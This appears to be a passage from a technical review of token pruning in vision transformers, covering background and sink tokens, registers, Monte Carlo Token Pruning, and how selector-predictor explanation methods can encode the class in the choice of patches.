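On Waterbird200, the selector often assigned objects in the unfamiliar backgrounds to parts of the bird. With eight parts, the overlap between the kept patches and the bird's true outline was 68.6%. When Aniraj and colleagues removed patches that looked unlike the training examples of their assigned part, the overlap rose to 72.4% and accuracy rose from 86.2% to 86.9%.

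The selector can also learn background objects as parts. On MetaShift with eight parts, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, probably because cats were usually indoors in the training photographs. Excluding this part from the predictor's input raised accuracy on the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7%. A similar problem occurred in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. One part covered the centre of the chest, which often contains drainage tubes, a sign that doctors have already treated the patient. Excluding it improved performance on the hardest group of images.

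The mask was useful in these cases because it was early. The furnishings were visible among the kept patches, so a person could notice and remove them. With a late mask, the furnishings could have affected the answer through the cat's tokens, even though the picture would have shown only the cat.

The background can affect which patches an early mask keeps, even if the mask keeps no background patches. For example, a selector might keep a bird's beak when the bird is over water and its wing when the bird is over land. Both masks would look reasonable, so one could detect the background's influence only by changing the background and rerunning the selector.

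### Does a deep token still represent its own patch?

A pruning mask draws each token at the position of the patch it came from. Although tokens mix their contents at every block, the evidence suggests that a token deep in the network usually still has much to do with that patch, at least with its appearance.

*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) describes networks that reconstruct an image from the tokens inside a vision model. Altering some of a vision transformer's tokens produced noise only in the corresponding patches of the reconstruction. By contrast, in DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, the details of each location were spread over many tokens.

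*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that patch tokens remain mostly local, even deep in the network, until the last layer mixes them. The paper demonstrates this with a model that has no class token in its first 11 layers and, in the 12th, receives one whose content is the same for every image. After that layer, each patch token contained roughly the same information about the whole image, and a single one was enough to classify 75.75% of the images correctly, averaged over all patch positions.

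These findings limit the leak but do not rule it out. A token can store its own patch in detail and also carry a little information from elsewhere, which a network trained to reconstruct the image could ignore. In the three-patch example, the head's token is still mostly about plumage after the layer, but its small second number can determine the answer. Wyatt and colleagues saw signs that DINOv3's patch tokens had already gathered context by the middle of the network. Some models also contain sink tokens, which hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch (see the next section).

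Even if a token mainly describes its own patch, it may not hold evidence for the class in a form the classifier can use. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this with patch decoding, which feeds a patch token to the final classification layer as if it were the class token and uses the score for the image's true class as the patch's score. For a photograph of an elephant, one might expect high "elephant" scores on the elephant and low ones around it.

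For each image, they compared the average score of the patches on the object with the average score of those in the background. They called a model:

- aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of the images;
- inverted if it scored higher in less than one third;
- unexplainable if the share was in between.

The images came from PartImageNet++, a dataset with known object outlines. For most classifiers, the scores came from the second-to-last layer, because training has no direct effect on the final layer's patch tokens when the classifier uses only the class token.

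Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, and in 13 of those the object scored higher than the background in about 98% of the images. Two versions of DINOv2 were unexplainable, and four models were inverted. In DeiT-S, the most extreme of the four, the object scored higher in only 1.4% of the images. DeiT-B, a larger model from the same family, was aligned, with the object scoring higher in 92.2%. DeiT-S still classified 90.6% of these images correctly, so inversion was not a sign of poor classification.

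In CLIP and similar models, which learn to match images with captions, the background usually scored higher than the object. For these models, the score was the similarity between a patch token and a sentence such as "a photo of an elephant". In each of 41 models, the object scored higher in at most 22.5% of images, and for a given architecture this share tended to fall further with more training data and longer training.

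Schaffer and colleagues found that token magnitude did not explain the inversion in DeiT-S. Object and background tokens had similar magnitudes, and the inversion remained when they compared only the directions of the vectors. In small transformers trained on artificial images, the outcome changed with how strongly the object stood out from the background noise. It could also vary between training runs on the same kind of data that differed only in their random starting point.

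They also proved that training for accuracy cannot, in general, determine whether patch decoding is aligned. Their proof uses a transformer with a single attention layer and a task with one object hidden among noise. By varying one number in the transformer's weights, α, they obtained infinitely many versions that all compute the best possible classification rule and give identical outputs. Patch decoding is aligned on average if α is positive and inverted on average if α is −1 or lower, and it becomes uninformative as α grows very large in either direction.

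A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the object's patch starts with 1 unit of evidence for its class and the background patches start with 0. Attention adds 0.5α units to every token, and the final layer divides by α. The class token starts with no evidence, so its score is 0.5 for any α. Each patch token also keeps its original content, which bypasses attention, so the object's score is 0.5 + 1/α and the background's is 0.5. With α = 2, the object scores 1.0. With α = −2, it scores 0, below the background, although the classifier's answer has not changed. The proof shows that inversion is compatible with perfect classification in this small model, but it does not explain why DeiT-S became inverted.

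The result for DeiT-S is relevant to pruning because DeiT is, according to Haurum and colleagues, the most common starting point for work on token reduction. DeiT-S is also the base model in many of the experiments described so far, including those on EViT and IA-RED². However, Schaffer and colleagues measured the original, unpruned model. Most pruning methods train it further, which could change how its tokens decode.

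Patch decoding does not test whether a token-selection mask is faithful. The class token receives patch information through one more attention layer, which can reverse the sign of what the patches contain, so an inverted map does not show that DeiT-S recognises an elephant by the grass around it. A mask that keeps the elephant could still be faithful. The results do undermine the assumption that a kept token must contain evidence for the class in the form that the final layer uses. They also make a decoding map a poor way to confirm a mask. In DeiT-S, the map would usually highlight the background that the mask removes. In an aligned model, a match would show only that the map and the mask both pick out the object, not that the object's patches determined the answer.

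## Why do models keep patches that show no part of the object?

Many token-selection masks keep some sky, grass or floor along with the object. A background patch may be useful to the model because it gives evidence about the scene, contains a spurious cue, or has a token that stores information about the whole image.

Scene evidence is background that makes a class more likely in general, as open sea makes a gull more likely than a hen. A spurious cue predicts the class in the training images but not where people use the model, such as the indoor furnishings that iFAM learned to keep in photographs of cats. The network uses both in the same way, so the mask doesn't show which kind a kept patch is.

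When the network uses a patch's token for storage, what the patch shows hardly matters. The network has largely overwritten the token with information from the rest of the image, and another patch of plain background could have worked equally well. Someone who reads the mask as showing which parts of the image were evidence would be wrong about that patch, even though the network kept using its token.

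### Background that carries evidence

Parts of an input that look empty can help to identify it. Lee and Lee (2025) studied this with sound recordings in *Token Pruning in Audio Transformers*. An audio transformer receives a recording as a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and divides it into patches as a vision transformer divides a photograph. In their example, the sound of a crying baby would be harder to distinguish from a siren without the short silences between cries.

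Lee and Lee applied Top-K pruning in the 4th, 7th and 10th blocks of two audio models, AudioMAE and AST. The models dropped many pauses and much of the padding, but they kept some quiet patches while dropping louder ones. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes, AST reached 94.1% accuracy when each pruning step kept the half of the patches with the most attention, compared with 89.4% when each step kept the loudest half.

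In another test, they sorted the patches into five groups by loudness and removed the two quietest groups at different depths. Without pruning, AST's accuracy on ESC-50 was 95.1%. It fell to 88.6% when they removed the quiet tokens after the first block, but only to 94.7% when they removed them after the fifth, probably because the other tokens had already taken in the useful information from the quiet patches. This suggests that the quiet patches served as evidence, since a token used for storage should still be needed in later blocks. The quiet patches mattered less for recognising single spoken words. Removing them after the first block lowered AudioMAE's accuracy by 0.9 points on that task and 2.6 points on ESC-50.

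Photographs show similar signs. *Revisiting Token Pruning for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (Liu, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that chooses which tokens to process at each of nine layers. It mostly skipped uniform areas such as bare ground but processed textured background near objects in more layers. A detector has to find where an object ends, so the texture just outside the outline may well be evidence.

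### Tokens that store information about the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several vision transformers, often on plain background. In a 40-layer version of DINOv2, the tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (the norm is the length of a token's vector). Most tokens had norms below 100, but about 2.4% exceeded 150. Researchers now call these high-norm tokens sink tokens because they tend to receive a lot of attention.

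The sink tokens emerged around layer 15, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. To find out what they contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. These models predicted a patch's position in the image correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of sink tokens. They also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from sink tokens. But sink tokens were much better for identifying the species in the CUB bird photographs, where one sink token gave 84.9% accuracy, one ordinary token 18.6% and the class token 91.3%. The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet, where a sink token gave 69.0% accuracy and an ordinary token 65.8%.

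Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They therefore added registers, which are extra tokens that, like the class token, start from learned vectors and correspond to no patch. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared, and ImageNet accuracy changed by no more than half a point.

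The location of the storage is largely arbitrary. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the sink tokens in OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in the feed-forward network of one layer. They could move a sink token to a patch of their choice by making these neurons highly active there and inactive elsewhere, and they used this method to arrange sink tokens in the shape of a heart.

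They could also move the sink out of the image and into an added token initialized to zeros, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. When they switched the neurons off without providing a replacement, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore needs the stored information, but not in any particular patch.

The reason models use the background this way is less certain. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) attributes it to "lazy aggregation". On this account, training rewards the model only for describing the image as a whole, and global attention allows it to do so through irrelevant background patches. Registers would then remove only part of the problem.

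A highly attended background patch is not always a sink token in this sense. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models and found that some patches in DINOv2-L received very high attention although their tokens had ordinary norms. It also found high-norm tokens in small models such as DeiT3-S, whereas Darcet and colleagues had found them only in the three largest versions of DINOv2.

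The information in the high-norm tokens depended on the architecture. In DeiT3-M, they classified the image more accurately than ordinary tokens did (79.0% against 69.2%). In PVT, which reduces the resolution of its token grid in stages, they were less accurate (63.5% against 69.3%). Interpreting a kept background patch as storage therefore requires checking that model.

### Why selection by attention tends to keep sink tokens

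The class token attends strongly to sink tokens, so Top-K and related rules rank them near the top. *Bifocal* (2026) shows three images in which many of the highest-ranked patches lie on sea, grass or sky. Subtracting the part of each token's attention that its norm explains moved more of the selection onto the object.

*Bifocal* concerns vision-language models, in which a vision transformer turns an image into tokens and a language model uses them to answer questions. The input images sometimes have blank padding. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that attention-based pruning consistently kept tokens from this padding. Excluding those tokens raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.2%. When the padding mirrored the edge of the photograph instead, the attention sinks shifted to structured parts of the background.

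Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, measured how much this harms the selection. They outlined the foreground of each image with a separate program, then pruned the tokens of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, in several ways. On average over five sets of questions, selection by class-token attention worked better when restricted to the foreground, especially under heavy pruning. Choosing foreground tokens at random worked about as well as choosing from the whole image by attention.

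This is strong evidence against reading the attention ranking as a ranking of importance, but the background may still be useful. Takezoe and colleagues replaced the attention score with a small trained network, which raised performance from 94.6% to 96.1% of the unpruned model's when 64 of 576 tokens remained. But they also reserved a tenth of the places in the first pruning step for the tokens that differed most from those already chosen. Some questions concern the background, so their method deliberately keeps some background patches.

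The depth at which tokens are selected also matters. Wyatt and colleagues found that in SigLIP 2, only 3.1% of the five highest-norm tokens at the end of the network were already among the top five after three blocks, compared with 80% after six. If other 12-block models behave similarly, a mask made before the fourth block is too early to favour sink tokens, but later masks of the same image could include them.

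Some pruning rules keep irrelevant patches for other reasons. Liu and colleagues observed that Evo-ViT, an attention-based method, kept background patches at the bottom left of an image from its first layer onwards. They suspect the cause is its scoring rule, which updates the scores of kept tokens only, so a dropped token cannot return.

### Monte Carlo Token Pruning

Wyatt and colleagues tested how much a model depends on each token by removing tokens at random and recording how the prediction changed. Their method, Monte Carlo Token Pruning, works on a trained model without retraining it to cope with missing tokens. They applied it to eight models and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each divided into 441 patches.

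The method runs the first l blocks on the whole image, then runs the remaining blocks on only the class token, any registers and a random set of about 10% of the patch tokens. In a 12-block model, l is 0, 3, 6 or 9, and l = 0 is early masking. The method draws 1,000 random sets per image at each value of l.

The kept patches form squares of 3 by 3 or 7 by 7. Scattered single patches preserved so much of the image that the prediction hardly changed whichever ones remained. Their average impact was 0.02, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for squares. Using squares makes the result less precise, because neighbouring patches are usually kept or removed together.

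The impact of token i is

Δᵢ = E[p(ŷ) | i kept] − E[p(ŷ) | i removed]

where ŷ is the class that the unpruned model predicted, p(ŷ) is its probability after pruning, and E is the average over draws. If the probability of "gull" averages 0.60 in the draws that keep a patch and 0.45 in the others, the patch's impact is 0.15.

Wyatt and colleagues then measured how much of the impact lies outside the box that human annotators drew around the object. They set negative impacts to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to one, which gives each token a share qᵢ. The off-box mass is

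m = (sum of qᵢ outside the box) / (share of patches outside the box)

Dividing by the share of patches outside the box corrects for the box's size. If the box covers 40% of the patches and 18% of the positive impact lies outside it, then m = 0.18/0.60 = 0.3. Impact spread evenly over the image gives m = 1, so a value of 0.94 means the impact is almost unrelated to the object's position, not that 94% of it lies outside the box. The measure includes only correctly classified images, and it treats any background inside the box as part of the object.

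With pruning at the input, off-box mass was between 0.31 and 0.36 for seven of the models and 0.94 for SigLIP 2. On average, SigLIP 2's positive impact lay along the edges and corners of the image.

SigLIP 2's impact maps were also less consistent across depths than those of the other models. Wyatt and colleagues ranked the tokens by impact at each of the four depths and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.28 for SigLIP 2 and between 0.75 and 0.91 for the other models. They call this high consistency in the other models coherent aggregation. Random variation between draws does not explain SigLIP 2's low average, because its rankings correlated at 0.56 to 0.88 when they repeated the procedure at the same depth with different draws.

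### What happens when pruning removes the sink tokens

SigLIP 2 was the only one of the eight models without prefix tokens, Wyatt and colleagues' term for tokens that precede the patches, such as the class token and registers. The largest norms in DINOv3 were mainly in the registers, which pruning never removes, while those in SigLIP 2 were in a few background patches. Each draw keeps about 9% of the patches, so any given one of these sink tokens is missing from roughly ten draws out of eleven.

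To test whether this was the cause, Wyatt and colleagues protected the five highest-norm tokens from pruning. As controls, they protected five random tokens or added an empty register. They also used the method of Jiang and colleagues to move the high-norm activity into an added register, which they never pruned. The table gives off-box mass by the number of blocks completed before pruning. Stability is the share of draws that preserved the original prediction when pruning followed the sixth block.

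| Model and change | 0 blocks | 3 blocks | 6 blocks | 9 blocks | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, unchanged | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 8.7% |
| Five highest-norm tokens protected | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 36.6% |
| Five random tokens protected | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 11.7% |
| High-norm activity moved to a register | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 30.9% |
| Empty register added | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 8.7% |
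| DINOv3, unchanged | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 49.4% |
| DINOv3, prefix tokens removed | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 3.9% |

Protecting five of the 441 tokens after the sixth block lowered off-box mass from 0.95 to 0.36 and raised stability from 8.7% to 36.6%. Protecting five random tokens made little difference. The figures for both the protected and unchanged versions of SigLIP 2 exclude the same five positions, so the improvement does not come simply from leaving the sinks out of the map.

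Most of the benefit remained when the stored information was held in a register, which corresponds to no image patch, while an empty register gave no benefit. The model had therefore depended on the information in the sink tokens rather than on what those background patches showed.

Protection did not help at the input, where no token yet contains information from the rest of the image. SigLIP 2 also rarely formed new sink tokens once most of its patches were missing. A high-norm token was present by the sixth block in only 7% of draws after pruning at the input and 14% after pruning at the third block. Protection at the third block still lowered off-box mass to 0.67, although most of the protected tokens would not have become sinks in the full model. When a sink did form by the sixth block, it was a protected token 92% of the time.

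In DINOv3, by contrast, removing the class token and four registers after the sixth block reduced stability from 49.4% to 3.9% and the average correlation between depths from 0.90 to 0.34. The final classifier used only the average of the patch tokens, so a missing class token at the output did not cause these drops. Because the experiment removed all five tokens together, it does not show how much the registers contributed on their own.

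Wyatt and colleagues did not test any existing pruning method, and SigLIP 2 was their only model without prefix tokens. They think attention-based and learned selectors already tend to keep sink tokens, but it is unknown how much explicitly protecting these tokens would help those methods.

Their maps also come from severe pruning. Raising the nominal keep rate from 10% to 75%, with pruning after the third block, increased DINOv3's off-box mass from 0.31 to 0.64 as the impact of individual tokens became much smaller. The figure of about 0.3 therefore depends on the keep rate and may not hold at the rates ordinary pruning methods use.

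### Sink tokens that the model no longer needs

Many methods for vision-language models prune tokens only after the vision transformer has finished processing the image. By then, the sink tokens have already played their role in its computation, and the language model may not need them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that removing visual sink tokens at the language model's input caused no measurable drop in performance. The attention they had received moved to sink tokens in the text.

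Some researchers therefore recommend removing them. *Sink-Token-Aware Pruning for Fine-Grained Video Understanding in Efficient Video LLMs* (2026) argues that the vision transformer's sinks take up places that more informative tokens could fill. *ASAP* (2026) describes a method that uses the main sink token to locate the background, then compresses it into a single token. With 128 tokens, the method scored 86.2% on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the image. The unpruned model scored 85.9%.

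Sink tokens can hinder a vision transformer in its final layers. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) replaced them with nearby ordinary tokens in the final layers of CLIP, which then matched images with captions more accurately. On one dataset, the correct match came first in 37.5% of cases, up from 35.3%. This is compatible with the results for SigLIP 2 if sink tokens matter most in the middle of the network. However, depth probably does not fully explain the difference, because protecting SigLIP 2's sinks still helped after nine of its 12 blocks.

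Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, compared which image tokens different pruning methods keep in LLaVA-1.5. They sorted the tokens into sink tokens, "alive" tokens with content specific to the image, and "dead" tokens, a large group that is almost the same for every image. FastV, which selects by attention, and DART, which removes tokens that duplicate a few reference tokens, both tended to keep sink tokens. DivPrune, which selects a varied set, dropped more of the sink and dead tokens. None of the three methods was best on all ten sets of questions.

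Kim and colleagues then protected the tokens in one role at a time from pruning, while still keeping half of all tokens. Protecting alive tokens raised average performance by 1.1% to 1.3% with all three methods. Protecting the vision transformer's sinks made no difference with FastV or DART, which already tended to keep them. With DivPrune, it lowered performance by 0.2%. Surprisingly, protecting dead tokens raised DivPrune's average by 0.9%.

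One possible reason is that dead tokens each receive little attention but are so numerous that together they receive much of the total, so removing most of them may change how the remaining tokens interact. But Kim and colleagues fixed the number of kept tokens, so protecting dead tokens also removed others, including sinks. They warn that their results do not show that dead tokens contain useful visual information or have a causal role. A patch's usefulness to the model can depend on which other patches remain.

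### How to read a kept background patch

If a model needs a sink token, a mask that keeps it accurately reflects the computation but misleads readers about which parts of the image mattered. Suppose a model like SigLIP 2 recognises a gull, and the mask keeps the bird and a patch of sky in the corner. Deleting the sky token halfway through the network may change the answer, so the token counts as necessary, even though the sky itself may have had no bearing on the answer. Keeping that patch also lowers the mask's agreement with where people look, for a reason unrelated to how the model recognises gulls.

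Deleting a token removes both its stored information and whatever it still holds about its own patch. An experimenter can separate the two by changing what the patch shows and rerunning the model with the network intact. If the patch was evidence or a spurious cue, replacing sky with forest should change the probability of "gull". If the token was only storage, the model should be able to use the new patch or another one in the same way, so its answer should stay much the same. Distinguishing scene evidence from a spurious cue requires images that break the usual link between background and class, such as those in Waterbird200.

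Registers make masks look cleaner, but the masks are still incomplete. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that, in a model with registers, the class token's weighted sum includes the registers as well as the patches. A token-selection mask covers only the patches. The registers have no location in the image, but they may hold information from anywhere in it, including from patches that the network later discards. A DINOv3 mask that showed only the gull would still omit the class token and the four registers. Without those five tokens, the model kept its prediction in only 3.9% of draws.

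## Can the choice of patches give away the answer by itself?

Early masking hides the content of discarded patches from the predictor, but not the positions of the kept ones. A selector that has processed the whole image can therefore classify it first and encode the class in the positions of the patches it keeps. The predictor would then output the correct class even if those patches showed nothing relevant.

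### A code made of positions

A selector that keeps one patch out of 196 has 196 positions to choose from, enough to give each of 10 or 100 classes its own position but not each of ImageNet's 1,000. If it keeps two patches, it has 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 possible pairs, or about 19 for each ImageNet class.

A simple code is to number the patches from the top left and list the pairs in order: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on up to 1 and 196, then 2 and 3, and so on. The first pair stands for the first class, the second for the second class, and so forth. If "gull" is class 300, its pair is patches 2 and 107. The predictor can read this code because every token contains a vector for its position. With 1,000 classes, the last pair is patches 6 and 41, so every mask would include one of the first six patches in the top row, which in many photographs show only sky.

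Such masks would soon make a viewer suspicious, but a code that uses more patches can produce masks that look plausible. There are 1,235,780 ways to keep three patches, and if a bird covers 60 patches, 34,220 of these triples lie entirely on the bird. If the code spread the classes evenly over all triples, about 34 of the triples on the bird would stand for the correct class. The selector could always keep one of those, so a mask that falls on the object may still be a code for the class.

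### Why joint training rewards the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that a common way of training explanations favours this outcome. They examined L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a selector and a predictor together to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the image, s is the mask, and m(x, s) is the image with the unselected parts blanked out. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class y. R(s) is a penalty that grows with the number of selected parts, and λ sets its weight. (L2X fixes the maximum number of parts instead of using a penalty.)

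Suppose R(s) is the number of kept patches and λ is 0.01. A mask that keeps 20 patches of a gull and lets the predictor reach a probability of 0.99 scores −0.01 − 0.20 = −0.21. A mask that keeps two patches of sky, which stand for "gull" in an agreed code and lead to the same probability, scores −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03, so training would favour the code.

Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the image determines the class without ambiguity, and there are no more classes than features to select from, the best solution never selects more than one feature. The proof counts the available masks. With D features and K classes, a code needs at most j features, where j is the smallest number for which

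C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j) ≥ K

and C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For 196 patches and 1,000 classes, masks with at most one patch give 1 + 196 = 197 possibilities, which is too few. Adding the pairs gives 19,307, so the limit is two patches instead of one. Ambiguous images do not prevent the code, because a mask can also stand for a set of probabilities, such as 80% gull and 20% tern.

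The proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find, but L2X came close in one experiment. It used a single selected pixel per image to correctly classify 96.0% of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

Joint training can also hide which features guided the selection. Jethani and colleagues use the term "control flow features" for features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps to predict whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant image and pass on only that image. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from the type of image, even though the explanation omits troponin. The selector described earlier,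 which keeps a bird's beak when the background is water and its wing when the background is land, would hide the role of the background in the same way.

They tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one number decided which of ten others determined the label. That one number mattered for every example, but the jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time.

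### Training on random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each part had a 50% chance of being hidden. The shape of a random mask is unrelated to the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the visible content. They then gave EVAL-X the parts each method had selected.

REAL-X, their own explanation method, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector learns to find small masks on which that predictor does well. If the selector keeps two patches of sky, its reward depends only on what the sky reveals about the class. BASE-X, a version included for comparison, trains the selector and predictor jointly.

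| Method | MNIST accuracy with its own predictor | MNIST accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Accuracy with the pixels L2X selected was little better than guessing among ten digits. Some of BASE-X's masks for the digits 1 and 7 contained few or no pixels, so even an empty mask can convey information about the digit. REAL-X also lost seven points of accuracy, although its predictor and the evaluator were trained on random masks in the same way. Its selector may have learned to exploit peculiarities of the predictor it trained with.

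The result was similar on chest X-rays. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart, and the selector chose square blocks of pixels, much like patches. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. About half of the images showed the condition, so guessing would score about 50%. On the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the deciding number every time, but it also selected more irrelevant numbers.

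### Predict, select, predict

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hidden extra step: a model presented as "select, then predict" can become "predict, select, predict", with the selector determining the answer. Its masks may then convey that answer through their shape, as in the pair code, or through the content of the selected patches, as with the plumage in the earlier waterbird example.

Their example of well-chosen content is a film review that mentions Iran and contains the word "disappointed". Suppose "Iran" is the stronger sign of a negative review in the training data, because "disappointed" also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. If it selects that word only when it has already decided that a review is negative, the word becomes as reliable a sign for the predictor as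 "Iran" was for the selector. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would then reverse the answer, even though the highlighted word looks like a sensible reason for it.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) considered using selector-predictor models to test other explanation methods, since these models appear to reveal which features are relevant. She concluded that the features they select may not always faithfully explain their predictions.

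Training the predictor on random masks prevents it from learning an arbitrary code, but is less effective when the selected content is itself associated with the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used statistical associations between words and labels to build explanations that encode a prediction in the choice of words. With ten words per film review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy on these explanations, too high for the test to flag them as encoding. The words carried some evidence for the label, so an evaluator that uses only their content would not reject them.

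### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both arbitrary codes and hidden reasons. An explanation encodes if knowing that the selector chose these particular features improves the prediction beyond what the features' values reveal. In symbols, encoding means that

p(y | x_v = a, s = v) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

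for some explanations that actually occur, where v is the set of selected features and a is their values. A mask that always keeps the same patches cannot encode, because its choice carries no information.

One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. We can think of them as a bird's head, its wing and the background. The class matches the head's value 90% of the time when the background is water, and the wing's value 90% of the time when it is land. The selector keeps the head over water and the wing over land.

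Suppose the selector keeps the head, and the head's value is 1. Someone who knows only that value should give class 1 a probability of 70%, the average of 90% for water and 50% for land. Someone who also knows how the selector works can infer from the mask that the hidden background is water, and raise the probability to 90%.

EVAL-X does not reliably penalise encoding. Puli and colleagues proved that if nothing limits the choice of masks, the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. This guarantee fails when the selector may keep only one feature. In the bird example, the encoding selector gets an average log-probability of −0.44 from EVAL-X, while a selector that always shows the background, and so does not encode, gets a worse score of −0.69. Pruning also limits the size of the mask, so a good EVAL-X score would not rule out encoding there either. Puli and colleagues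 propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does.

### Random replacements instead of blanks

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to joint training but change what the predictor receives in place of hidden features. A fixed blank tells the predictor exactly which features the selector hid. Their method replaces hidden values with random draws from the values that the same feature takes in the data, so that the predictor cannot easily tell a replacement from an original. The mask is continuous during training, and each feature becomes a blend

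zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ

where xᵢ is the original value, x̂ᵢ is the random draw, and mᵢ lies between 0 and 1. This also makes the selector easier to train, because a slight change in mᵢ slightly changes the prediction.

Ellinson and colleagues proved that joint training with fixed blanks can favour hiding a relevant feature, even without the earlier proof's limit on the number of classes. The label only has to depend on which range the feature falls in. For instance, if only the sign of a number matters, the selector can hide the number whenever it is negative, and the predictor learns that a blank means "negative". When both signs are equally common, the system can hide the number half of the time without losing accuracy. In experiments on artificial data much like those of Jethani and colleagues, INVASE identified the deciding number as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%,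 while the median for both Hide&Seek and REAL-X was 100%.

They criticize REAL-X because its predictor has to handle arbitrary subsets of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. In a vision transformer, the predictor would probably do poorly on very sparse masks. If each of 196 patches has an even chance of remaining, nearly all training masks keep between 77 and 119 patches. The predictor would then be trained on almost no masks that keep only ten patches, though varying the keep rate during training could help.

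Replacing hidden patches with random draws can still leak the answer. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. But they treat the set of kept features as fixed, whereas the selector chooses it after processing the input. Suppose a patch is light or dark with equal probability, regardless of whether the bird is a gull or a tern. The selector keeps the patch if it is light and the bird is a gull, or if it is dark and the bird is a tern. Otherwise, a random draw replaces it. The predictor then receives a light patch for a gull or a dark patch for a tern 75% of the time, so it can use an irrelevant patch to reach 75% accuracy instead of 50%.

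In practice, the method draws each replacement independently of the other features. This worked well on tables of numbers. On handwritten 3s and 8s, both Hide&Seek and REAL-X consistently marked the left-hand arcs that distinguish the two digits. But in a photograph, a patch taken at random from another image would often clash with its neighbours, so a vision transformer might learn to recognise the replacements.

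### How far the argument reaches token pruning

DynamicViT, IA-RED² and iFAM each train a selector and a classifier on the same task, although IA-RED² alternates between training the two. Their selectors can use information from the whole image, except for the first selector in IA-RED². That selector scores patches before they have exchanged information, so it cannot coordinate its choices across patches to encode the class.

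IA-RED² is closest to the proof's setting because it also rewards smaller masks. DynamicViT aims for a fixed keep rate, so a code that needs only a few patches brings no benefit. At a high keep rate, the choice of patches could still encode the class, since there are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to keep 137 of 196 patches, but the code would be less useful because the visible patches usually contain enough evidence for the class.

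In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, random masks came close to the accuracy of the best pruning method, even though a random choice of patches can't carry information about the answer. Most of the accuracy is therefore achievable without using the choice of patches as a clue, although a model trained with a selector might still have learned to use it.

Most pruned models also have an easier way to pass on a decision than through the choice of patches. In L2X, the masked input is the only connection between selector and predictor. In DynamicViT, by contrast, the class token can carry the class past every pruning step, so there is little benefit to encoding it in the positions of the patches.

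iFAM blocks that route by masking before the predictor's first block, which makes encoding a more serious concern. One of its training losses even teaches the selector to classify the image. Its part-shaping losses restrict the masks it can produce, and freezing its predictor, which leaves little opportunity to learn a code, lowered its accuracy only slightly. This suggests that iFAM's accuracy doesn't depend heavily on a learned code, but it does not test for one directly.

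Freezing the whole classifying network gives better protection. When Liang and colleagues applied Top-K to a trained DeiT-S without retraining it, the later layers could not have learned to associate masks with classes. But a trained selector in front of a frozen network could still choose patches that push the network towards a particular answer, like the selector in the film review example.

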